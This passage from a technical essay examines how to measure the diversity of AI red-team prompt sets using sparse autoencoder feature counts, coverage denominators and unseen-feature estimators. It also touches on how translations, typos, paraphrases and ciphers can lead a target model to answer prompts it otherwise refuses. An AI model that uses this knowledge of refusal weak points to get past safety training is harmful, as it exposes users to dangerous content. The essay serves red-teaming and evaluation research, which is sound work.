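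Both E and L could be zero, so the inequality doesn't even show that clustering produces errors. Its proof supports a narrower conclusion, which *Less is Enough* also draws, that the two methods have different objectives. Showing that features are the better units would require a standard independent of both methods, such as the number of separate faults found in a target model.

### Why a classifier is a favourable test

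FAC has a natural advantage in toxicity detection. The classifier is built on the same model whose activations define the features. As a simplification, suppose that it scores a query x by adding up its features with learned weights:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on x. If no training example activates the feature for impersonation, training has no evidence about that feature's weight. The classifier may then miss a query like E, whose harm lies mainly in the impersonation. Each newly covered feature removes one such gap, so it would be surprising if FAC and AUPRC were unrelated.

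Red-teaming has no step like this. A set that includes E covers impersonation whether the target refuses E or writes the fraudulent email. Twenty versions of A could activate the same features and so count only once, yet the target might refuse nineteen of them and answer one. The project page for *Less is Enough* gives two differently worded questions about cheating in an exam as an example of redundancy, because both strongly activate the same feature. That seems right for training, where going from one example per missing feature to two raised AUPRC only from 49.12 to 49.16. For red-teaming, calling the two questions redundant is a guess that the target would respond to both in the same way.

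The advantage also shrinks on tasks that depend less on recognising a topic. Data from the FAC method raised the accuracy of three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 0.31 to 1.51 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the gains were 0 to 1.53 points. *Less is Enough* suggests that such tasks use processing spread over many layers, which features from one layer may miss. Refusal could depend on similar processing, or it could depend mostly on recognising the topic, in which case FAC would be more likely to help.

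### Gradients and SAE embeddings

Prismatic Synthesis, a method by Jung and colleagues (2025), measures diversity with the model's gradients instead of a feature count. An example's gradient is the list of small changes to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. Training on either of two examples with similar gradients changes the model in nearly the same way, however different their wording, so the method generates data for regions of gradient space with few examples.

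In *Less is Enough*, the FAC method scored higher than Prismatic Synthesis on toxicity, by 62.60 to 52.11 with LoRA and by 49.12 to 45.43 with head-only training. In the head-only test, Prismatic Synthesis did better than all the other methods compared with FAC. FAC also scored higher on predicting people's preferences, by 76.22 to 70.73, and on following instructions, where its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.26 per cent, compared with 8.94 per cent for Prismatic Synthesis.

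These results come from Jung and colleagues, who developed the rival method, and the tasks suit that method. They designed Prismatic Synthesis to improve reasoning, where the FAC method's gains are small. Gradients are also harder to use for red-teaming. Computing one requires a correct answer to measure the error against, so the tester would first have to write a suitable reply to each prompt.

*Less is Enough* reports that Yang and colleagues, who also used SAE features to select data, trained strong models on much less data than usual. Like the FAC experiments, their work measures how well a model learns.

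Jiang and colleagues compare features with other ways of describing texts, without any training. They report that SAE embeddings match or beat ordinary embeddings at finding texts by a property such as tone, and that users can group texts by one chosen property. This would help with a prompt like D, because a tester could compare its request with those of other prompts separately from its story form.

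They also tested whether features could identify known differences between collections of texts. GPT-5 rated how closely the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average rating was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect, such as a top feature for replies in an "organized" tone that was about transitions between questions and answers in teaching material.

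Comparing different chatbots' replies by their features revealed larger confirmed differences, on average, than asking a language model to read the replies. It also took fewer tokens, 3.5 million instead of more than 25 million in the comparisons that involved many models. So feature counts can pick up differences in style and behaviour that matter to people. But these experiments test how well features describe texts, and features that describe texts well may not predict where a target model will fail.

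### Whether the features must come from the target

If a single reader model, like the one Jiang and colleagues use, works as well for red-teaming as the target model itself, a tester could measure the diversity of prompts for a closed model without seeing its activations. But that result would weaken the main argument for feature counts, that they reflect how a particular target processes the prompts.

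*Less is Enough* has some evidence on this. The researchers found missing features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated one data set from them, and used it to train classifiers based on three models.

| Model trained | Baseline | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 | 10.15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 | 19.57 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 | 16.76 |

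The two models that had supplied no features gained more than the one that had. *Less is Enough* takes this as a sign that the models share a feature space, but the table alone doesn't show that. Only text passed between the models, and useful examples of toxic requests could help any of them. The table also has no data set from another method for comparison.

The researchers then tried every combination of three models as the feature source, the generator and the classifier. None of the three did best with its own features. Llama's features helped Qwen by 1.60 to 5.13 points more than Qwen's own did, depending on the generator. Llama's features were also the best for Mistral, and Mistral's were the best for Llama.

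This is fairly strong evidence that training data for a toxicity classifier doesn't need features from the model being trained. But the sources may differ in more than feature quality. Mistral had the most missing features and Qwen had the fewest clearly toxic ones, so the lists of features to work through differed in length.

The result may not carry over to red-teaming because, unlike a query's toxicity, whether a prompt causes misbehavior depends on the target model. Another model's features would show that prompt C is in German, but not whether this target handles it differently.

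### An experiment that would settle it

None of these comparisons counts separate failures in a target model. A direct test would start with a large pool of red-team prompts from many sources, such as human testers, jailbreak templates, translations and trained attackers. Without using any of the competing measures, the tester would divide the pool into non-overlapping sets, some narrow and some broad, with the same number of prompts and the same total length.

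Before seeing any replies, the tester would score every set of prompts by distinct-n, Self-BLEU, the Vendi Score on an external embedding, clusters of the target's activations, and the number of dictionary features. Each measure would also need a version restricted to harmful content, with the same judge deciding what counts, so that feature counts didn't benefit from relevance labels that the other measures lacked. Counting features from a different model as well would show whether the target's own features are necessary.

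The hardest part is deciding when two failures are separate. Grouping them by embedding or by features would favour whichever measure used the same method. The tester could instead group them by what fixes them. Suppose the target answers harmful prompts A, B and C. The tester trains a copy of it to refuse A, while checking that it still answers harmless questions. If the copy now refuses B but still answers C, then A and B count as one failure and C as another. This requires a training run for each failure, so the tester might apply it to a sample and have people who haven't seen the scores group the rest.

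The analysis should test, on held-out sets and targets, whether adding the feature count to the text scores and the attack success rate improves predictions of the number of separate failures. This would take far more than eight sets. If the true correlation were around 0.5, eight sets would give an interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, 60 sets would give about 0.28 to 0.67, and 200 sets would give about 0.39 to 0.60.

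## What to divide the feature count by

A prompt set that activates 3,000 features may have reached nearly all the features it could, or only a small fraction of them. To turn the count into coverage, a tester has to divide it by the number of features on some list. At least four lists are plausible, and they give quite different coverage for the same prompts.

### Four possible denominators

In the invented dictionary of 12 features, prompts A to F activate features 1 to 10. Feature 11 (poisoning) is active only on other texts, and feature 12 is never active. Suppose a judge considers four features relevant to red-teaming: 2 (break-in intent), 7 (impersonation), 9 (harmful request) and 11. Suppose also that the anchor set, a reference collection of texts, activates all four. For the last row of the table, the tester's starting set is A and B, which activate features 2 and 9 but not 7 or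 11.

| Denominator | Features on the list | A to F | A alone | A and F | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 1 to 12 | 10/12 (83%) | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| Features that are ever active | 1 to 11 | 10/11 (91%) | 45% | 55% | 64% |
| Relevant features active in the anchor set | 2, 7, 9, 11 | 3/4 (75%) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Relevant features missing from A and B | 7, 11 | 1/2 (50%) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

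Dividing by the whole dictionary gives the share of the SAE's features that the prompts activate. It requires no judge or reference texts. But a tester can inflate the score with unrelated text. For example, adding the bread question F to A raises it from 42 to 50 per cent. Dead features, which are never active, also make 100 per cent impossible, as feature 12 does here. This matters less when an SAE has few of them. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a public collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

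Leaving dead features out of the total gives the share of features known to be activated by some text that the prompts activate, though F still raises the score. The tester needs a large collection of texts to find out which features are ever active, and a smaller collection gives a shorter list and a higher score. If the collection contained only A to F, the six prompts would score 100 per cent.

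Dividing by the number of relevant features in a list drawn from an anchor set is closer to what a red-teamer wants than dividing by F, which adds nothing. The result is the share of known harmful content that the prompts reach, so it depends on what the anchor set contains. If the anchor texts were all about burglary and activated only features 2 and 9, prompt A alone would score 100 per cent. A tester could therefore inflate the score by taking the anchor texts from the same narrow source as the prompts. RACC's list of clusters is likewise limited by its calibration set.

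Dividing by the features missing from a starting set shows how much of the gap new prompts fill. This helps in deciding what to add, but it doesn't describe the whole set. The starting set, A and B, scores zero by definition, although it covers half of the relevant features. The score also changes with the starting set. If the tester had started with only F, all four relevant features would have been missing, and A to F would score 75 per cent instead of 50.

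### Features that benchmarks leave uncovered

The choice between a full and a filtered list has practical consequences for benchmarks. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to look for subjects that benchmarks fail to test. Its main results use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias.

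They average each feature's strength over the tokens of each test item, so that long items don't dominate, and add up these averages over the benchmark. They then divide each feature's total by the mean total across all features, so a score of 1 means the feature is as active as the average one. A feature counts as missing from the whole suite if its mean score over the ten benchmarks is below e⁻⁵ (about 0.007).

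By this standard, 314 features, or about 1 per cent, were missing from the suite. They included features for an assistant explaining its limitations and for regulatory compliance. Individual benchmarks missed many more, and all but one missed at least 30 per cent. One of the least covered features in the suite was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role play. That subject matters to red-teamers, but none of the ten benchmarks is a set of jailbreak prompts, so the result doesn't show that red-team sets neglect it.

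A "missing" feature here can still be weakly active, because the score is relative. A few features were far more active than the rest, which raises the mean and pushes weakly active features towards the cut-off. The size of the full dictionary is also unclear. Bohacek and colleagues say it has over 45,000 features, which fits the figure of 1 per cent, but the index numbers they give for individual features run above 64,000. They may have left out features without labels.

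A language model also labelled which features were relevant to each benchmark. The relevant share of the Llama dictionary ranged from 4.9 to 34.5 per cent. For the benchmark with the lowest share, a set of questions could in principle activate 95 per cent of the dictionary without activating any relevant features.

Bohacek and colleagues nevertheless use the full dictionary for their main statistics, because a filter would introduce the judge's selection bias. They accept that the full dictionary includes poor and near-duplicate features, and they recommend filtered lists only for inspecting particular gaps. Their reasoning suits a general survey of benchmarks, but the case for a filter is stronger in red-teaming, where a tester who used the full dictionary would get credit for questions about irrelevant topics such as bread. Reporting both scores would show how much the judge's choices affect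 the result.

Some of the gaps match facts that don't depend on the SAE. In SWE-Bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, features for compilation and computer security were among the least covered, and none of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. This match is better evidence of a gap than a plausible feature label, though anyone could have found the same gaps by reading the list of projects.

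### What FAC's percentages measure

The formula in *Less is Enough* divides by the number of relevant features that the anchor set activates, so FAC can exceed 100 per cent. If the anchor texts are only about burglary, A to F activate three relevant features and the anchor set activates two, so FAC is 150 per cent. Counting only features that the anchor set also activates would cap the score at 100 per cent, but it would leave out impersonation, which the anchor set lacks.

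The published percentages don't seem to follow this formula. They fit shares of the relevant features that were missing from the starting data:

| Task | Missing features | Reported FAC | Number of features that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 214 | 81.78% | 175 |
| Predicting preferred replies | 312 | 87.82% | 274 |
| Following instructions | 2,004 | 91.37% | 1,831 |
| Steering flattery | 5 | 80.00% | 4 |
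| Steering self-preservation | 7 | 71.43% | 5 |

*Less is Enough* doesn't describe the percentages as shares of 312 features, so this is an inference from arithmetic. But coincidence is unlikely, because all six coverage figures for predicting preferred replies (three thresholds for each of two methods) match a whole number of features out of 312. Possible shares are about 0.32 percentage points apart, so an unrelated figure with two decimal places would have about a 3 per cent chance of matching one.

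Dividing by the number of missing features can give a very different impression from dividing by the number of features in the whole anchor list. Suppose the anchor set activates 1,000 relevant features and the starting data activates 786 of them, leaving 214 missing. New examples that activate 175 of the missing features fill 82 per cent of the gap, and the combined data covers 96 per cent of the anchor list. If the starting data had lacked only 20 features and the new examples had activated 10 of them, they would have filled only 50 per cent of the gap, even though the combined data would have covered 99 per cent of the list.

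The number of missing features also depends on the number of anchor texts. For toxicity, the researchers used 8,637 examples, a tenth of a conversation dataset called HH-RLHF. The full dataset would probably activate more relevant features, some of which would also be missing from the starting data.

### How thresholds and labels change the result

The activation threshold can affect FAC as much as the prompts do. For toxicity, coverage was 81.8 per cent at a threshold of 0, 45.8 per cent at 1 and 40.7 per cent at 2, consistent with 175, 98 and 87 of the 214 missing features. So 77 of the 175 features covered at a threshold of 0 (44 per cent) never activated above 1 in the new examples.

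The denominator appears to have stayed the same while the threshold rose. For predicting preferred replies, coverage fell from 87.82 to 52.24 and then 41.99 per cent, and all three figures are consistent with a denominator of 312 features. If a feature's activation never exceeds 0.6 in the anchor set, requiring it to exceed 1 in the new examples is too strict. Applying the threshold to the anchor set as well would remove such features from the denominator, so coverage might fall less.

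Comparisons at a single threshold are more dependable. The researchers compared their full method, which shows the generator a strong and a weak example of each feature, with a simpler version that shows no examples. They ran five comparisons at each of the three thresholds. The full method had higher coverage in 14 of the 15 and tied in the other. The size of its lead varied with the threshold. For toxicity, it was 12.2, 4.7 and 8.9 points.

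The list of missing features also depends on the relevance labels. GPT-4o mini rates each feature "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and *Less is Enough* counts a "Maybe" as relevant. Deliberately flipping 10 per cent of the labels produced a list with a Jaccard similarity of 82.13 per cent to the original. Flipping 20 per cent lowered the similarity to 66.54 per cent.

Replacing 43 of the 214 features, or 20 per cent, with 43 others would give the second figure, since the two lists would then share 171 of 257 features in all. Replacing 21 fits the first figure. The test therefore seems to have replaced relevant features with an equal number of irrelevant ones, which changes the list less than a judge that errs on 20 per cent of all features would. If such a judge evaluated 2,000 features, of which 200 were relevant, it would keep 160 of the relevant ones and add 360 irrelevant ones, and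 the similarity would be only 160/560, or 29 per cent.

Two graduate-level annotators checked GPT-4o mini's labels by independently examining the texts that most activated each feature. A feature counted as relevant or irrelevant only if both agreed. For toxicity, they confirmed 84 per cent of the features as relevant and 5 per cent as irrelevant, leaving 11 per cent unclear. They confirmed 85 per cent as relevant for predicting preferred replies and 86 per cent for following instructions. The paper's text and table describe this check inconsistently. The text gives a sample of 100 features per task with about 5 per cent unclear, while the table gives 200 features with 9 to 11 per cent unclear.

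If the 84 per cent figure also holds for the 214 missing features, about 34 of them are doubtful. Coverage of the other 180 could be from 78 per cent, if the new examples activated every doubtful feature, to 97 per cent, if they activated none. The audit also covered only features that GPT-4o mini had accepted, so it doesn't show how many relevant features were wrongly rejected. Those features are left out of the denominator, so a set of prompts that never activates them doesn't get a lower coverage score.

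### Estimating how many features are reachable

Instead of choosing a list, a tester can estimate how many features the prompts would eventually activate if testing continued. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of animals. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A species could be a path through the program in fuzzing and a feature in red-teaming.

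Software testers need such estimates because analysing a real program's code cannot establish which parts are reachable, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the approach as independent of the programming language, the testing objective and the technique for generating tests. Applying it to prompts is therefore a natural extension.

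The estimates rely on rare features. Let n be the number of prompts, S the number of features seen so far, f₁ the number active in exactly one prompt and f₂ the number active in exactly two. Then

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

expected new features from the next prompt = f₁/n

The first formula comes from the statistician Anne Chao, and the second from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 prompts activate 4,000 features, of which 600 are active in exactly one prompt and 300 in exactly two. The estimated total is about 4,600 features, so the prompts have activated about 87 per cent of them. The next prompt should activate about 0.6 new features.

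Chao's formula can be derived by assuming that every rare feature is active in λ prompts on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of rare features active in zero, one and two prompts should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The second and third terms give λ = 2f₂/f₁, which is 1 in the example. The number of unseen features is f₁/λ, or f₁²/(2f₂), which is 600. If rare features differ in how often they are active, the true number of unseen features is on average higher than the estimate, so the estimate is better treated as a lower bound.

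*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) explains why f₁/n also works when each sample can have many features. If a tester removes one prompt, the feature count drops by the number of features active only in that prompt. The average drop over all n prompts is f₁/n, which is a good estimate of how many new features one more prompt would add. This estimate can be more than 1 because a single prompt can introduce several new features.

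The rate falls as testing continues, so another 1,000 prompts wouldn't add 600 features. Böhme gives a formula for m further prompts, in which f₀ is the estimated number of unseen features:

new features from m prompts = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

For m = 1,000, this comes to about 380. Longer forecasts are riskier. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the Good–Toulmin estimator, another common method, performs well until the sample doubles but can become unstable beyond that.

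Böhme tested the approach with a fuzzer called AFL. After 12 hours on an image-processing program, AFL had found 4,944 paths, or 77.6 per cent of the total estimated with Chao's formula (about 6,370). After 24 hours, it had found about 150 more, which brought it to 97.9 per cent of a new estimated total of about 5,200. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was therefore probably too high, and the second was too low. The estimates were still informative, because they correctly indicated that many paths remained after 12 hours and few after 24. Over six programs, Böhme found reasonably low bias, which decreased as the number of inputs grew.

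### When the estimates fail

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Adaptive search breaks this assumption because earlier results affect what it tries next. AFL, for example, keeps inputs that reached new paths and alters them further. In one of Böhme's forecasts, AFL had executed 70.5 per cent of a program's statements after 10 minutes, and the formula predicted 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 per cent, and Böhme attributes the increase to the adaptive sampling. An attacking model that discovers a new kind of jailbreak could cause a similar jump.

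An attacker can also settle on one successful idea, as Perez and colleagues' model did with questions about invisibility. Most features would then be active in many prompts and few in just one, so estimated coverage would be nearly complete. Böhme states that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. For red-teaming, 95 per cent coverage would mean 95 per cent of the features this source of prompts could activate, which may be a small part of those human attackers could activate.

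Near-duplicates cause another error. Suppose the tester adds a paraphrase of each of the 1,000 prompts, and each paraphrase activates exactly the same features as its original. The features that were active in one prompt are now active in two, so f₁ falls to 0. The estimated total drops from 4,600 to 4,000, and estimated coverage rises from 87 to 100 per cent, even though the paraphrases added no new features. Removing near-duplicates first would reduce this error, which could be serious for sets as repetitive as AdvBench.

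Accidental activations instead raise the estimate because many of them occur in only one prompt. If 200 of the 600 features in the example were active by accident, removing them would lower the estimated total from about 4,600 to about 4,070. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the activation threshold. It also includes harmless features unless the tester calculates S, f₁ and f₂ from relevant features alone.

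Features that tend to occur together make the number of new features from any one prompt less predictable, but they don't bias the expected number. An average of 0.6 could mean that most prompts add one feature or none, or that one prompt in a hundred introduces a new subject with 60 features. Ayed and colleagues derive limits on the error by assuming that features activate independently. Under that assumption, if prompts activate 50 features on average, the root-mean-square error for 1,000 prompts is at most about 0.32. Because features for related subjects occur together, that limit may not hold for real prompts.

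The result also depends on how finely the tester divides what is being counted. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the same estimators to text written by language models, and groups similar statements into species by their shared words. With a strict standard for similarity, nearly every statement was its own species and the estimated chance that the next statement would be a new species stayed near 1, so the supply seemed unlimited. An SAE's dictionary avoids this by fixing the units in advance, but the estimate can't include patterns that have no feature in the dictionary, and a different dictionary could give a different total.

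### Comparing counts without a denominator

A tester who only wants to know which of two prompt sets is more diverse doesn't need a denominator, because dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The ranking is therefore the same whether the denominator is the whole dictionary or only the features that are ever active. A relevance filter can change the ranking because it changes which features are counted.

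The sets must still be equally large. If one is larger, the tester can calculate the average count for random subsets of it. If feature i is active in nᵢ of n prompts, the average over all subsets of k prompts is

average count for k prompts = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, k)/C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that a random subset includes at least one prompt that activates feature i. Three prompts chosen at random from A to F activate 7.45 features on average, while A, B and C together activate only 6. The lock question, its paraphrase and its translation are thus less varied than a typical trio from the set.

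Plotting the average for every k shows how quickly new prompts stop adding features. It can also reveal that one set has more features than another at 100 prompts but fewer at 1,000, which a comparison at a single k would miss. Unlike an estimated total, the plot does not directly show how much remains untested.

*Qwen-Scope* uses a related idea to look for redundancy in benchmarks. It considers a benchmark redundant if feature coverage levels off early as items are added, because many items activate the same features. It takes features only from the last token of each item, so each item can add at most 50 or 100 features, depending on the SAE.

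This could help a tester shorten a prompt set, but it can also remove prompts the tester needs for comparison. In the invented dictionary, C, D, E and F together activate all ten features, so A and B look redundant. But without A, the tester has no plain English request to compare with C, the German one. If the target answered C, the tester couldn't tell whether the German had made a difference.

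## What a dictionary misses: absent features and reconstruction error

Every denominator so far is a list of features already in a dictionary, so a count based on it misses two things. The first is any concept that the target model represents but the dictionary has no feature for. The second is the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and the sum of the active features, which is never exactly zero.

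### Concepts without a feature

A feature's absence from the dictionary can raise coverage. In the invented dictionary, prompts A to F activate 10 of the 11 features that are ever active, all but the one for poisoning. A smaller dictionary might not have that feature, and the same prompts would then score 10 out of 10, although none of them is about poison.

Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary seemed to have features for only about 60 per cent of them. To check for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five strongest features at the last token, and had the model describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. This method would have missed a feature that ranked below fifth or was poorly described, so the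 true share may be a little higher than 60 per cent.

They also studied which concepts get a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had one and rare ones usually didn't. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below

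1 / number of features that are ever active

The largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity" has about 12 million active features, so a concept needs to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of having its own feature. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active features.

The FAC dictionary in *Less is Enough* has only 65,536 features and was trained on about 127 million tokens of text. If the rule carried over, a concept would need about 1,900 mentions in that text to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from a different model and type of SAE, but few unusual attacks are likely to have appeared that often.

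A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could specify New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State. The reconstruction would then contain the concept, but a count of distinct features would miss it. If earlier prompts had already activated both features, the first prompt about New York City would add nothing to the count.

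### The text that trained the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two texts were similar mixtures. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B, helps separate the two factors by comparing two SAEs trained on that model's activations, one on web text and the other on chat text. It tests whether each SAE can reconstruct the refusal direction, a single direction in the activations that strongly affects whether the model refuses.

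The web-text SAE could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was coarse and steered the model less effectively than the refusal direction did. The chat SAE did better on both counts. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the SAE's training text. Missing the concept of refusal would be a problem for red-teaming, but the report acknowledges that the web-text dictionary may have spread it over many features instead.

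Failing to find a feature doesn't prove that it is absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that respond to whether a question can be answered. Dictionaries for Gemma 2 had good ones, but the standard search method missed them. The paper found none in the Llama 3 dictionaries it tested.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The activations therefore contained information about harmful intent that the features did not provide in an equally usable form. That information could have been in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over many features, and either would be a problem for a diversity measure that counts features.

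Prompts can also differ from the dictionary's training text in length. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites an observation by Anders and Bloom that features learned from texts of one length fail to generalise to longer ones. A jailbreak with several pages of role play could be longer than the texts the SAE was trained on, even if those texts covered its subject.

### How unusual prompts change the count

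Red-teamers deliberately write prompts that safety training may not have anticipated, such as ciphers, rare languages and invented scenarios. Many of these are also rare in the text used to train SAEs, so the features that would represent them are among the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. A set of prompts can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage of the dictionary's features even if none of those features represent what is new about its most unusual prompts.

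Unfamiliar text can also raise the count. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, then added typos to new stories. They counted the distinct features active anywhere in each text. With a typo in every word, the count at layer 6 was nearly 30 per cent higher than for the clean version. A tester could therefore make A look more varied by adding typos to it.

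Suresh and colleagues call the extra features largely spurious, meaning unrelated to anything in the text. But some may represent the misspellings, and typos can change what a model does. When 5 per cent of the words in a set of exam questions had typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. The number of active features in that model also rose as the typos increased. A higher count may therefore reflect a real change in processing even if the features' labels make no sense.

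Their test on 9,938 jailbreak prompts suggests the same thing. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success against Llama 3.1 8B. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Choosing the features this way guaranteed some difference, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

These results come from SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. A Top-K dictionary such as FAC's fixes the number of active features at each token, so an unfamiliar input can only change which features are active there or increase the reconstruction error. Typos could still raise the number of distinct features over a whole prompt.

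### Features plus error

An activation x is the sum of what the dictionary rebuilds and what it doesn't:

x = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + e

Here vᵢ and zᵢ are the direction and strength of feature i, b is the decoder's offset, and e is the error. A feature count uses only the z terms.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary has only two features: locks, in the direction (1, 0, 0), and questions, in the direction (0, 1, 0). It has no feature for German, which the target represents in the third number. Prompts A and C then compare as follows.

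| | A (English) | C (German) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4, 3, 0.5) | (4, 3, 2) |
| Strength of locks, questions | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Reconstruction | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Error | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Share of squared length in the error | 1% | 14% |

Prompts A and C have the same active features at the same strengths, so no threshold or weighting can separate them, but the target can still treat them differently. Suppose a later layer subtracts three times the activation's third number from its first, and the model refuses if the result is positive. The result is 2.5 for A and −2 for C, so the model refuses A and answers C. The same calculation on the reconstructions gives 4 for both.

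FAC has no term for the error, so it would count C as a repeat of A. In real dictionaries the error can be large. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained.

### What the error consists of

The most detailed study of this remainder is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE they looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, which divides the error into two parts:

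e = Bx + n

Bx is called the linear error and n the nonlinear error. An absent feature should appear mainly in the linear error. In the example, the error is always the third number of the activation, so a fixed matrix can predict it exactly, and adding a feature in the direction (0, 0, 1) would remove it. Other errors don't follow a fixed linear rule. For instance, a Top-K SAE drops a weak feature only at tokens where k other features are stronger, and no single matrix can reproduce that comparison.

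Typically, about half of the error was linear, though the share varied from 15 to 72 per cent between SAEs. The error's size was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear formula explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its squared length, though it predicted less well in the first and last few layers. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, which might explain part of the linear error but not all of it. If shortening were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

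Engels and colleagues also tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error differ by training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left about 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with about 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that absent features lie mostly in the linear part.

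These figures may not hold for red-team prompts. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, but many red-team prompts are shorter than 200 tokens. Their texts were also general documents, not chats or attacks.

### What dropping the error does to the model

Researchers test whether the target uses the information in the error by replacing an activation with its reconstruction, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Engels and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than expected. Both parts therefore affect what the later layers compute.

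According to Engels and colleagues, earlier work by Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. This suggested that the reconstruction error is unusually important. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, found that the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. Most random directions probably have little meaning for the model, so they were a weak baseline. The later result still matters for measuring diversity, because it suggests that losing the error disturbs the model about as much as an equally large difference between two texts' activations.

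However, the loss is an average over all kinds of predictions, so it doesn't show how often the error affects a refusal. A small average increase could hide a large effect on a few prompts.

### Why a larger dictionary helps only in part

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million features that had no counterpart in the one with 1 million. But under the frequency rule, a concept ten times rarer needs about ten times as many active features, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may have to grow in the same proportion.

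Adding features also doesn't guarantee that they will be used. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the second largest but only about 4.3 times as many active ones, because the share of dead features rises from 35 to 65 per cent. Better training can reduce this waste, as the low rates of dead features in *Qwen-Scope* suggest, but it doesn't change the relationship with frequency.

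Larger dictionaries also have less reconstruction error, but not all of the error shrinks. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the linear part fell as dictionaries grew and the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, provided that the number of active features per token was held fixed. In some other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly. When they extrapolated these trends to much larger dictionaries, some of the linear error remained too. Tokens that small dictionaries reconstructed badly also tended to be reconstructed badly by large ones. If one dictionary reconstructs passages of a jailbreak badly, a larger one trained in the same way may well do so too.

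Engels and colleagues kept one set of dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder, which chooses the features for each activation, with a search algorithm that used the same number of features. Total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear part.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on medical text leave very little error of either kind, and concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. A large nonlinear remainder may therefore be avoidable, since broad training data may be part of the cause. But low error doesn't show that the SAE has learned every feature, because it could rebuild the activations by combining features, as with New York City, without having one for each concept.

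Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would be only one of several possible descriptions of the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, advise treating a dictionary's features as a useful way to break down activations, not as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

### Training the dictionary on red-team text

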